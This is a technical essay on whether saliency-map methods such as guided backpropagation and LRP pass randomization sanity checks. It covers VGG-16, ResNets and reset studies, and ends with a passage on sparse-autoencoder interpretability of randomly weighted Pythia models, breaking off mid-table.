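LRP's emphasis on positive contributions could produce the same resemblance for a worse reason. Consider a random unit with 512 input channels, as in the upper convolutional layers of VGG-16, all equally active at some position. Over random draws of the weights, the sum of their contributions averages zero, so its size and sign depend entirely on the draw. The sum of the positive contributions alone varies by only about 6 percent around its average. A rule that kept only positive contributions would therefore return nearly the same map for any random weights, a copy of the summed activations.

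The bias was probably weak in the random layers, where it would do most harm. Samek and colleagues recommend the γ-rule for the lower convolutional layers, and if γ decayed from the bottom upwards, it was close to 0.01 in the random layers. Hiding parts of the photographs and recording the partly random VGG-16's scores would show how much of the similarity is faithful, but Binder and colleagues ran their occlusion tests only on trained networks.

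### How far the argument reaches

Both arguments depend on the trained part φ, which shrinks as the cascade moves towards the input. The first few layers respond to most small variations in brightness, so a shallow φ rules out fewer pixels than a deep one can. Once every layer has been randomized, φ(x) is x. The first argument then rules out no pixels, and Theorem 2 implies only that brighter pixels tend to contribute more, as they did in the weighted sum.

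Randomizing single layers shows the same limit. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports that guided backpropagation maps stayed almost unchanged whichever layer was randomized. Gupta and Arora found that gradient times input on VGG-19 showed the bird in their photograph whichever layer they randomized. When the lowest layer is randomized, there are no trained layers beneath it to explain the similarity. For gradient times input, an obvious candidate is that the method multiplies the gradient by the image.

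By these arguments, the maps should be somewhat similar but not identical even when all the convolutional layers are intact, because new upper weights should at least rearrange the scores among the pixels to which φ does respond. In the *Hidden Monotonicity* test, those layers were intact, and the SplitLRP maps barely changed. *Hidden Monotonicity* attributes this to a property of its method, which makes changes in the final weights largely insignificant for the relevance that reaches the pixels.

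Binder and colleagues go further and claim that, past a certain point, only a less faithful explanation, such as a noisy one, could change more. Such a limit must exist if some pixels stay irrelevant, but they don't calculate it for any image. Grad-CAM's smooth maps changed as soon as the output layer was randomized, which is a reason to think the limit often allows a large change.

The paper doesn't dispute the test's premise that changing a model's parameters should change its predictions and, through them, the explanation. It questions the test's practical purpose, on the grounds that a partly random network is implausible and nobody would deploy one. This objection is weaker, because a control condition doesn't have to be something anyone would use.

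### Randomizing from the bottom up

If the trained lower layers cause the problem, the cascade could start at the input instead. Binder and colleagues suggest that this bottom-up order might behave differently, because it destroys the strongly activated features that Theorem 2 starts from. They did not test this.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomized VGG-16 and ResNet-18, a small residual network, both from the top down and from the bottom up. (Two of them, Leander Weber and Sebastian Lapuschkin, also worked on the earlier paper.) In both orders, accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance, about 0.001, as soon as one layer was randomized. The maps' SSIM tended to fall faster from the bottom up, and the methods differed less from one another. Guided backpropagation and LRP-z⁺, a rule that uses only positive contributions, had seemed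 almost unaffected from the top down but changed more from the bottom up.

So the loss of accuracy is a poor guide to how much a map should change. A random output layer makes every classification a guess, even though the features beneath it are intact. Hedström and colleagues also computed LRP explanations for an intermediate layer. Randomizing the lowest layer disrupted the explanations of both the intermediate layer and the output. Randomizing the top layer affected only the explanation of the output, and did so less than randomizing the lowest layer.

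These results fit the view that trained lower layers keep the maps from changing much during a top-down cascade. They don't show that the bottom-up scores are more accurate, since noisier maps can also make SSIM fall faster. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly. Hedström and colleagues suggest this may be due to SSIM's sensitivity to noise, and they call for more studies before anyone relies on the new ranking.

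Both orders also end with the same kind of fully random network. They can give different results at the stages in between, but a method whose map is still similar to the original at the end fails in either order. Hedström and colleagues therefore suggest skipping the intermediate stages and comparing the trained network directly with a fully random one. This removes the influence of trained lower layers, though the architecture can still make the two networks respond to some of the same pixels.

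## A ResNet-34 with one residual branch randomized

Every signal in VGG-16 has to pass through every layer, so new weights in one layer disturb everything above it. A residual network gives the signal a second route. Each of its blocks computes

y = x + F(x),

where x is the block's input, carried along the skip connection, and F is the residual branch, which contains the weights. Suppose x is 5 at some unit and the trained branch adds 1, so that the output is 6. If random weights make the branch subtract 1 instead, the output is 4. The branch now does something quite different, but the next block still receives roughly what it received before.

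ResNet-34 has 16 of these blocks, arranged in four stages. Each branch contains two convolutional layers, conv1 and conv2, with batch normalization after each. The grid of positions shrinks at the start of the second, third and fourth stages, so the skip connection there needs a small convolution, called a downsampling layer.

Binder and colleagues took a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet and randomized conv2 in the third block of each stage, one block at a time, keeping the trained weights everywhere else. For each of the three photographs from their VGG-16 experiment, they plotted the 1,000 class scores before randomization against the scores afterwards. They describe the correlation as significant, without giving a coefficient, and infer that the model stays largely unchanged.

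Because the output layer keeps its trained weights, the class scores keep their meaning. But each of these correlations is computed across classes for a single photograph, whereas a saliency map concerns how one class's score responds to changes in the photograph. If the trained network tended to score some classes higher than others on every photograph, the plots could show a positive correlation even for a randomized network whose scores didn't depend on the photograph. Comparing one class's score across many photographs would have avoided this problem.

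The maps give more direct evidence for the network's last block, whose second convolution is layer4.2.conv2. Binder and colleagues explained the score for the correct class using LRP-β in the convolutional layers and LRP-ε in the output layer. At the sum x + F(x), LRP splits the relevance between the skip connection and the branch, and each share can be traced to the pixels separately. Binder and colleagues report that the skip connection's part of the map stayed practically the same after randomization. The branch's part changed strongly, but it was weaker, so the complete map barely changed.

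### Splitting the score and the map

This result follows from a short calculation if the layers above the block behave almost linearly. Let x now stand for the photograph, s(x) for the input to the randomized block, θ for the randomized weights, and h for the layers above the block. The class score is

f(x; θ) = h(s(x) + F(s(x); θ)).

Suppose that h(u) ≈ v·u + c over the relevant range, where v and c are constants. Then

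f(x; θ) ≈ v·F(s(x); θ) + [v·s(x) + c] = A(x; θ) + B(x).

New weights in the branch change A but not B. Methods that satisfy the linearity principle, such as the gradient map, gradient times input and integrated gradients, produce maps that split into the same two parts.

LRP's basic rule produces the same split here, although LRP does not satisfy this principle in general. A unit that contributes v(s + F) to the score passes the fraction s/(s + F) of that relevance to the skip connection, so the skip connection receives v·s regardless of what the branch adds.

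Here is an example with four pixels.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map of B | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Map of A, trained branch | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Map of A, random branch | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Complete map, trained | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Complete map, random branch | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The two maps of A have a cosine similarity of 0, so the branch has changed completely. The complete maps have a cosine similarity of 44/√(55 × 39), which is about 0.95, as is their rank correlation. Under the usual reading of the test, the method fails. But if the maps add up to the scores, both networks give this picture a score of 11, of which 10 comes from B. A method that returned only the map of A would pass the test perfectly while leaving out 10/11 of the score.

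How similar the maps should be depends on the relative sizes of the two parts. If both maps of A have length a, the map of B has length b, and all three are at right angles, the cosine similarity of the complete maps is b²/(a² + b²). That is 0.9 when the map of B is three times as long as the maps of A, but only 0.5 when they are equally long. A skip connection guarantees that B exists, but not that it is large.

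The linear approximation is safest for the last block. Only a ReLU, an average over positions and the output layer lie above it, so v changes only at units where the random branch turns the ReLU on or off. Thirteen blocks lie above the first-stage block that Binder and colleagues randomized. A disturbance there can switch many ReLUs in later blocks, which changes v and therefore B. They make their argument conditional on the approximation holding for a wide enough range of changes to the picture.

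They also suggest applying the test only to the part of the map that randomization can affect, for instance by leaving out what passes through the skip connection. That would remove the unfairness, but they concede that the correction would have to be adapted to each architecture, so the test would no longer be universal.

### What one random layer costs a trained network

If B usually dominates, a trained residual network should still work with one random branch. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) tried this in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, for reasons unrelated to saliency maps. They reset one layer or block of a trained network at a time, with no further training. They either restored the random values it had before training (re-initialization) or drew new values from the same distribution (re-randomization). The randomization test normally uses re-randomization.

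The choice between new random values and a layer's starting values matters a great deal in a network without skip connections. In a fully connected network for MNIST digits, giving any layer new random values reduced accuracy to guessing, but resetting any layer except the first to its own starting values left the network working well. This is probably because the trained layers had adapted to the particular random values around them. The network can therefore depend on a layer that hardly needed training.

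Residual blocks that could be reset to their starting values without much loss of accuracy could also be given new random values. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the skip connection dominates the branch in these blocks. Unlike these blocks, the output layer could not be given new values without a large loss of accuracy. The following ImageNet error rates are for re-initialization, averaged over all blocks except the first in each stage.

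| Network | Error when intact (percent) | Error with one block reset (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.7 | 38.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 32.8 | 33.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 31.7 | 32.4 |

These networks had no batch normalization, so trained normalization constants cannot explain the robustness. The lack of normalization is also partly why even the intact networks make so many errors. But in smaller residual networks such as ResNet-18, many blocks that were robust on easy pictures became sensitive on ImageNet. In the 2022 journal version, Zhang and colleagues call the two kinds of layer "robust" and "critical", and report that resetting a critical layer raises the error to nearly that of random guessing.

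ResNet-34 is also fairly small. In a more recent study, *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) examined whether a network's quality can be judged from its weights alone. In one experiment, they randomized the weights of one layer of a trained ResNet-34 at a time, ten times per layer, and measured the network's accuracy on ImageNet.

| Layer with new random weights | Mean accuracy (percent) |
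|---|---|
| None | 73.3 |
| conv2 in a residual branch | 36.4 |
| Downsampling layer on a skip connection | 15.8 |
| conv1 in a residual branch | 2.5 |
| First convolution of the network | 0.4 |
| Output layer | 0.1 |

Guessing gives 0.1 percent. Randomizing a conv2 layer removes about half the accuracy on average. The standard error implies a spread of about 20 points between runs, so the effect ranges from small to large depending on the layer. All four layers that Binder and colleagues chose were conv2 layers, the kind whose randomization reduces accuracy least in this table.

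Skip connections alone do not easily explain the result for conv1. The same skip connection bypasses both convolutions in the branch, so if B were always much larger than A, randomizing either one should do little harm. A possible explanation is that with a random conv1, the trained conv2 receives inputs unlike any in training and responds so strongly that A overwhelms B. Mason-Williams and colleagues do not investigate the difference. Measuring the size of the branch's output in both cases would show whether this is the cause.

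Accuracy is also an indirect measure of what a network computes, but for ResNet-34 it correlated almost perfectly with a more direct measure, the share of images on which the intact and altered networks gave the same answer. Neither measure shows which pixels the answers depended on, so neither can replace an occlusion test on the altered network.

Transformers, which also add the output of each attention or MLP step to a running representation, lose less accuracy. (An MLP step is two fully connected layers with a nonlinearity between them.) A vision transformer with an accuracy of 79.1 percent kept between 77 and 78 percent on average when one of its attention layers was random. Its accuracy fell to 52.8 percent when the first MLP layer was random, and to about 0.1 percent when either the output layer or the first layer, which turns patches of the picture into numbers, was random.

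Mason-Williams and colleagues could compare both kinds of reset on Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, because its developers published the starting weights. The intact model had an accuracy of 47.7 percent on a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Layer reset in Pythia-1B | Own starting values (percent) | New random values (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention queries, keys and values | 42.2 | 41.6 |
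| Attention output | 42.7 | 42.4 |
| First MLP layer | 33.3 | 32.2 |
| Second MLP layer | 41.1 | 41.0 |

In every row, the two kinds of reset differ by about one point or less. In the same study, a six-layer MNIST network without skip connections lost fewer than two points when one of its middle layers was reset to its own initial values, and about 87 points when the layer was given new random values. One would expect this contrast if Pythia's skip connections keep the damage from any one random layer small, whichever random values it has. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the contrast doesn't prove that the skip connections are responsible. The averages also hide that some layers matter much more than others, especially among the first MLP layers, where the standard error is about three points.

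The reset studies generally support the premise that randomizing a single branch can leave much of a trained network's function intact. They do not support exempting all residual networks from randomization tests. A method whose map barely changes when conv1 of a ResNet-34 is randomized is much harder to defend than one whose map barely changes when a branch of ResNet-152 is randomized.

### When every branch is random

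The branches can't all be dispensable at once. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, show why by writing out the blocks. For two blocks with branches F₁ and F₂,

y₂ = x + F₁(x) + F₂(x + F₁(x)).

At each block the signal can go through the branch or around it, so n blocks create 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Deleting one branch removes half of the paths, and deleting k branches leaves a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. A plain network has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it.

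Veit and colleagues deleted branches from a 54-block residual network trained on CIFAR-10. Removing one branch had no noticeable effect, except at the downsampling blocks, where the effect was modest. Removing ten raised the error from about 6 percent to about 20 percent, and removing twenty severely reduced performance. By contrast, removing any one layer from a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance.

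Ten deletions leave only about a thousandth of the paths, but the network was less fragile than this count suggests, because deletion mostly removes long paths and the network relies mostly on short ones. Nearly all of the gradient in training came through paths that used between 5 and 17 branches, although these make up only 0.45 percent of the total. By the paper's formula, ten deletions leave about a third of the paths that use 5 branches and about 1.5 percent of those that use 17.

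Deleting a branch disrupts the network less than randomizing it. Deletion sets the branch's contribution to zero and leaves only the skip connection's, whereas a random branch adds a wrong signal that later blocks must process. When Zhang and colleagues reset all the individually robust blocks together in a ResNet-152 trained on CIFAR-10, the network performed poorly. By selecting more carefully, they could reset about half the layers with a much smaller drop in performance.

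Random branches can still be useful to a network trained with them in place. Zhang and colleagues also trained ResNet-152 on ImageNet with most of its blocks frozen at their random starting values, and its error was 35.8 percent. When they removed those blocks before training, the error was 41.5 percent. A randomization test does not retrain the remaining layers, so they cannot adapt to the random branch.

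When every branch in a 16-block network is random, only one of the 65,536 paths avoids them all. De and Smith (2020) show in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* that the share of the signal this path carries depends on normalization. If the input to the first block has variance 1 and batch normalization rescales the signal inside each branch, every random branch adds a variance of about 1, so the input to block ℓ has variance ℓ. The branch in that block then supplies only 1/(ℓ + 1) of the variance of the block's output, and the skip connection supplies the rest. Without normalization, the output of each random branch has the same variance as its input, so the branch and the skip connection contribute equally and the variance doubles with each block.

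De and Smith conclude that normalization brings each block of an untrained network close to copying its input. But the small additions accumulate over many blocks. After 16 blocks, the original signal accounts for 1/17 of the total variance, or about 6 percent. Without normalization, it accounts for 1/65,536. The calculation assumes one linear layer per branch and no downsampling, so it is only a rough guide to ResNet-34. It also assumes that normalization uses the random network's own statistics, not the stored ones that *Playing the network backward* kept for its randomized ResNet-50.

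The other 94 percent still depends on the photograph, because it comes from passing the photograph through random filters. But computing the class score requires an output layer, which is also random in a fully random network.

The additive argument does not carry over to cascading randomization, because the constant part of the score, B(x) = v·s(x) + c, depends on the trained output weights for the class, which are contained in v. A standard cascade replaces those weights in its first step, so it changes both A and B before it reaches any residual branch. After that, only the trained structure in the activations below the random layers can keep a map similar to the original, as in VGG-16. Binder and colleagues apply the additive argument only to single-layer randomization.

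To estimate how much similarity to expect after randomizing one branch of a residual network, an experimenter can delete that branch, as Veit and colleagues did, and compute the saliency map for the resulting class score. A map that changes less than this estimate predicts is still suspicious. Randomizing the output layer gives no such reason to expect similarity. The argument is also of little relevance to the failures that Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2018, because their main results came from Inception v3, which has no skip connections of this kind.

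## Guided backpropagation, a method whose failure reflects a real fault

Guided backpropagation failed most clearly of the methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested in 2018, and its failure is the best argument for the randomization test. The method's rules explain why its maps hardly change when the network's weights are randomized, and the fault also appears in a trained network with its weights intact.

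### The backward pass

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) as a way to visualize the features that convolutional networks learn. It is a variant of an earlier technique, DeconvNet. Like the ordinary gradient, both techniques send a signal backwards from the output to the pixels, and the three differ only in how they handle a ReLU. Let y be the ReLU's input on the forward pass, and R the signal that reaches it on the backward pass.

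- The gradient passes R on if y is positive, and otherwise passes on 0, because a ReLU that is off doesn't react to small changes.
- DeconvNet ignores y and passes R on only if R itself is positive.
- Guided backpropagation passes R on only if both y and R are positive.

A negative R means that the unit lowers the class score. Guided backpropagation discards such units, so they can't cancel anything that arrives through other units. Take three pixels with brightness 1, 2 and 1, two hidden units, and two classes:

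h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₃), cat = h₁ − h₂, dog = h₂ − h₁.

Both units are on (h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 3), so the picture scores 1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog".

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient for "cat" | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient for "dog" | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation for "cat" | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation for "dog" | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Brightness is never negative, so the cat score is always x₂ − x₃. Changing pixel 1, even to black, has no effect on either class's score. Its gradient is correctly zero because the 2 that arrives through h₁ cancels the −2 that arrives through h₂. Guided backpropagation drops the −2 and gives pixel 1 the highest score for both classes. It also fails to show that pixel 3 lowers the cat score. The gradient maps for the two classes are exact opposites, while the guided maps have a cosine similarity of 0.8.

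With new output weights, pixel 1 still gets at least twice the score of either other pixel if at least one of the two weights is positive. The method would therefore tend to fail a randomization test here, and the failure would reflect a real fault, since the correct map follows from the formula.

A more charitable reading comes from *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which describes the method as showing which pixels give evidence for the presence of features that influence the output. A pixel can stand out only if some path of active units connects it to the output and every derivative along that path is positive. Pixel 1 has such a path, because it raises h₁ and h₁ raises "cat". The map correctly shows that this path exists but omits the other path, which cancels everything the first one adds.

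### Why the picture comes back

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analyze guided backpropagation in a random network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer. All weights are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance c². They find that the resulting map approximates the input image, whichever class it is computed for.

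To compute the map, one takes every filter that is on at a given position, multiplies a copy of it by the output weight connecting it to the class, and adds up the copies. Let p be the patch of pixels at that position. The filters that are on are those whose product with p is positive, so they all lean towards p. In other directions they point every way equally, and these components average out. Averaged over all random filters, counting those that are off as zero, a filter contributes

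(c/√(2π)) · p/‖p‖,

which is a scaled copy of the patch. The output weights, once the method has discarded the negative ones, average c/√(2π), which is positive. With many filters, the map therefore contains a copy of each patch at its own position, and together the copies make up the picture. For the ordinary gradient, the output weights keep their signs and average zero. The copies of the patch cancel, and only noise remains.

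The derivation requires many filters, treats every patch as having the same length ‖p‖, and ignores the borders of the picture. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels with three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most on the order of a thousand filters are needed to bring the error below 0.1. The filters must be small, because a long list of weights takes many more samples to average out. In their experiments, 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels were enough to produce a recognizable image of a cat, but a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller picture, the fully connected network did worse than a convolutional one with 64 filters.

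An untrained network does depend on the whole picture, but that doesn't make a map that looks like the picture faithful. The formula rules this out for small changes, because the correct gradient is noise. The map is not faithful for larger changes either. A patch's contribution to the random class score has a random sign and a typical size proportional to ‖p‖. This proportionality is the only regularity in the score that a faithful unsigned map could show. Guided backpropagation loses it, because it divides by ‖p‖ and so inserts every patch at the same strength, always with a positive sign.

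Nie and colleagues extend the argument to deep random networks by also assuming, as an approximation, that no single weight has much influence on whether a unit is on. The map from a random VGG-16 reproduced the fine detail of the photograph. The map from the trained VGG-16 was missing much of the background, because trained filters respond to particular patterns such as edges, and patches without those patterns switch few units on.

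The guided backpropagation map does depend on some of the network's weights. Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16 up to a chosen layer and left the rest random. Loading more convolutional layers removed more of the background, up to the first layer of the last convolutional group. Loading the layers after that made almost no difference. They also randomized single layers of the trained network. Randomizing the first convolutional layer blurred the map, randomizing a middle one brought background back, and randomizing a late one did neither.

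*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* had found no such change in guided backpropagation at any layer. Part of the disagreement comes from a bug in the 2018 code, which made the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stay identical for early layers. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) report in a footnote to *When Explanations Lie* that they confirmed the bug. It is therefore too strong to say that guided backpropagation ignores the model's weights, although it does ignore most of what the upper layers do.

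### Why the upper layers drop out

Sixt and colleagues give a more general reason for this that doesn't depend on the weights being random. They start with the z⁺-rule, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation that passes back only positive contributions. Each step back through a layer multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries, so the whole backward pass multiplies them by a product of such matrices.

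They prove that as the number of matrices grows, the product approaches a rank-one matrix cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors. The theorem assumes that the matrices settle towards a limit, and that this limit has no zero column and no two columns at right angles. A rank-one matrix turns any vector v into (γ·v)c, so the pattern across the pixels is always c, and v affects only its size and sign through the number γ·v. Once the product over the lower layers is close to rank one, the upper layers and the choice of class can affect only that number, and rescaling the map for display removes the number's magnitude.

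The columns of a non-negative matrix all point into the same quadrant. Multiplying by another such matrix mixes them in positive proportions, so the new columns lie between the old ones. For example, the columns of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Squaring the matrix raises the similarity to 0.976, and cubing it raises it to 0.997. Negative entries can undo this mixing. Multiplying the original matrix by one with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) gives a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 3), whose columns are at right angles.

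The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which keeps negative weights and removes only negative signals. Sixt and colleagues rely instead on measurements and on the analysis by Nie and colleagues. A rough argument suggests that the signals in guided backpropagation should merge too. With random weights, its backward pass works like a random ReLU network running from the output to the pixels, so two unrelated backward signals should become more alike at each layer, as two pictures do on the way forward. This argument treats the backward weights as independent of which units are on. It also leaves out the pull towards the input patch, which should make the signals merge faster. The ordinary gradient removes the same units from both signals, whether the signal there is positive or negative, so unrelated signals stay roughly unrelated.

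To measure the effect in trained networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the backward signal at a chosen layer with random numbers. They did this twice, passed both signals down by the method's usual rules, and computed the cosine similarity between them at each lower layer, a measure they call cosine similarity convergence. A value of 1 means that the signal from above no longer influences the map's pattern. They tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network for CIFAR-10, with 200 images and five random vectors per image.

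They tested guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation, RectGrad, Excitation Backprop, Deep Taylor Decomposition, PatternAttribution and DeepLIFT, all of which change the backward rules. Nearly all converged to a similarity of at least 0.99. On the six-layer network, the median similarity for the z⁺-rule was within a millionth of 1, so the effect doesn't need a very deep network. One version of layer-wise relevance propagation that weights negative contributions heavily converged less on VGG-16, but its maps were noisier.

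As expected, the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation did not converge, because in these networks it amounts to gradient times input. DeepLIFT was the only other method that did not converge. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but a negative weight can turn one into the other, so they can still cancel further down. When Sixt and colleagues prevented this switching, DeepLIFT converged too. This is good evidence that the lack of cancellation causes convergence, because the experiment changed only one rule of the method.

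### Another class, same network

These results imply that guided backpropagation will give nearly the same map for any class. An experimenter can check this without random weights by keeping the same trained network and photograph and computing the map for a different class.

Nie and colleagues compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images. In both trained and random versions of VGG-16, the average distance between the two maps was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation. Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random one. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In one example, they used the z⁺-rule to explain "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for the same picture. With both maps scaled to run from 0 to 1, the total difference between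 them was only 0.000371.

The objection from untrained computation doesn't apply to this check, because it compares two class scores from the trained network and doesn't use a random network. If the two nearly identical maps were both accurate, every pixel would have to affect the "cat" and "spaniel" scores in the same proportion, so nothing in the picture could be evidence for one animal and against the other.

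Some similarity between the maps is legitimate. The two class scores share every layer below the output, so Binder and colleagues' argument about pixels that don't affect the lower layers applies here too. Related classes may also depend on much the same pixels, as two breeds of dog probably do. But neither point explains why the maps are nearly identical for classes drawn at random from a thousand, because different output weights should at least change the relative importance of the pixels that do affect the lower layers.

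Noise lowers SSIM, so noise in the gradient may account for part of the gap between 0.4 and 1. The measurement with random backward signals avoids this problem. It shows directly that unrelated signals end up as the same map, without comparing methods by how different their final maps look.

The same methods failed the randomization test and the class check. When Sixt and colleagues ran the cascade on VGG-16, the saliency maps from the converging methods kept an SSIM close to 1 even after some of the convolutional layers were randomized, while the maps from the other methods changed. The methods split into the same two groups on ResNet-50. So for this family of methods, failing the randomization test reliably indicated a fault that the experimenters could confirm independently.

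Sixt and colleagues suggest that users took so long to notice the fault partly because, without a known correct map, people tend to blame the network when an explanation looks odd. Most pictures in the standard collections also show a single object, so a method that marks the same object for every class looks reasonable unless someone checks a second class.

### Success at finding pixels that matter

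The main evidence in the method's favour is the occlusion test by Binder and colleagues, in which guided backpropagation beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Using a trained ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, they measured how far the network's softmax output (the class scores converted to probabilities) fell as they replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches with blurred copies. The 30 patches covered up to about 13 percent of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph when they were 15 pixels wide, and up to about 4 percent when they were 8 pixels wide.

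An example shows how a map that barely depends on the class can do so well. Suppose the network gives a photograph of a bird a score of 9 for "junco" and 7 for "robin", and that hiding several parts of the picture changes each score by the sum of the changes from hiding each part alone.

| Hidden part | Head | Body | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost by "junco" | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Points lost by "robin" | 2 | 4 | 1 |
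| Map that ignores the class | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1 |

The last row is the average of the other two. It correctly ranks the bird above the background for both classes, so hiding what it ranks highest eventually removes 8 of the 9 points for "junco". A noisy map that ranks the background first does worse. But the class-blind map doesn't show that the network predicted "junco" because of the head, or that the body favoured "robin".

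Measuring the softmax output partly tests for that missing information, because the output depends on how far one class's score exceeds the others. With only these two classes, the probability of "junco" starts at 0.88. Hiding the head lowers it to 0.27, hiding the body raises it to 0.95, and hiding both brings it to 0.5. So a map that ignores the class can rank the wrong patches first and still do well once the whole bird is hidden. A stricter test would use photographs of two different animals and check whether the map for each class highlights the patches that, when hidden, lower that class's score relative to the other.

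The test may also favour guided backpropagation. It hides patches by blurring them, which removes sharp edges but barely changes a plain area such as sky. Guided backpropagation resembles an edge detector, so it tends to select the patches that blurring alters most. Binder and colleagues compared it with gradient-based methods and layer-wise relevance propagation, but not with an edge detector. If an edge detector did equally well, the result would be better evidence about blurring than about guided backpropagation.

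The other methods also have disadvantages. The gradient describes only tiny changes. Averaging over a patch works less well for noisy maps than for smooth ones, particularly if positive and negative scores cancel. Sarpong and Commey list occlusion among the methods whose unnatural inputs can lead to implausible explanations.

One proposed remedy, called ROAR, removes the highest-ranked pixels from the images and retrains the network from scratch, so that it has been trained on images with parts missing. According to Sixt and colleagues, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients do equally badly on ROAR, and both do worse than a random ranking of pixels. Guided backpropagation therefore loses its advantage over integrated gradients, but this result doesn't show which map is more faithful. Retraining produces a different network, which may rely on other pixels, and the original map was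 not made to explain that network.

Despite these reservations, the occlusion result makes it unlikely that guided backpropagation maps are worthless. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that maps of this type show the information from the input that the network used in its decision, rather than a score for each input. It adds that these methods have helped detect spurious correlations, where a network relies on something that merely happens to accompany the right answer.

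That reading fits the evidence if "used" means that the information got through the lower layers. Guided backpropagation shows reasonably well which parts of a photograph activate a trained network's convolutional features. It does not faithfully explain a class score, because it loses most of what the upper layers do with those features, including whether they count for or against the class. If a guided backpropagation map marks a label in the corner of a hospital X-ray, the radiologist learns that the lower layers respond to the label. The map could look much the same whether the label raised the score, lowered it, or had no net effect on it.

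## Language models with random weights explained by sparse autoencoders

Researchers have tested sparse autoencoders, as well as saliency maps, against random weights. Sparse autoencoders are a common tool for studying what a language model's internal activations represent. Like the SCDA maps of the untrained ResNet-50, they describe activations rather than what drove a particular output. Such a description is faithful if it is correct about the activations of the given network.

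Let x be a transformer's running representation of one token, called the residual stream, at one layer. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents many more features than x has entries by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to recover these directions. It computes

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

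Training brings x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of z, called latents, at zero. The TopK design keeps the k largest latents and sets the others to zero. Each column of W_dec is a candidate direction for one feature.

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers have a language model describe them. The model reads passages in which a latent is highly active and writes a description, such as "the word vegetables". *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test called fuzzing to score these descriptions. A language model reads the description and passages with highlighted tokens, and judges which highlights show where the latent was active. The score is the probability that it rates a correct highlight above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

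### Pythia with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- the model at step 0, with its own starting weights;
- a model with new random weights throughout, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
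- the same, but with the trained embeddings and output matrix left in place;
- a noise control, which keeps the trained weights but replaces the embedding of every token with random numbers, drawn afresh each time the token occurs.

For each version, they trained new TopK autoencoders on activations from 100 million tokens of text, usually at several layers, and scored 100 latents per autoencoder. In the largest model, the curves underlying the scores overlapped for the trained and randomized versions, while the noise control was close to chance. The randomized versions did relatively badly in the smallest model, but the gap between them and the trained versions was smaller in larger models. The autoencoders' reconstruction accuracy was also broadly more similar between trained and randomized models than between either and the control.

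The noise control scores at chance even though it keeps all the trained weights above the embeddings, while the fully randomized models score well without any of them. A token always enters the trained and randomized models as the same vector, but this is not true of the control. The scores therefore seem to depend heavily on consistent input vectors, which a network has even before training.

This consistency may survive many random layers partly because attention adds little from other tokens. An MLP step handles each token separately, so the same input always gives the same output, and only attention brings in other tokens. If random attention weights spread almost evenly over 100 earlier tokens with unrelated vectors of equal length, the average of those vectors is only about a tenth as long as any one of them. The residual stream at "vegetables" then depends mostly on the word itself,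 and an autoencoder can give that word its own latent. This argument is rough, and attention may be less even in the models whose random weights match the size of trained ones.

Heap and colleagues measured how much each latent depends on particular tokens. If a fraction pₜ of a latent's activation falls on token t, the latent's token entropy is −Σ pₜ log pₜ, which is zero when all the activation falls on one token. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the randomized models it tended to be lower and did not show this rise. The following latents from the 6.9-billion-parameter model illustrate the difference, though a few examples can't replace the averages.

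| Version | Layer | Description (shortened) | Active on | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 20 | Parts of surnames | "Dun" in "Dunham", "Jolie" | 0.639 | 0.900 |
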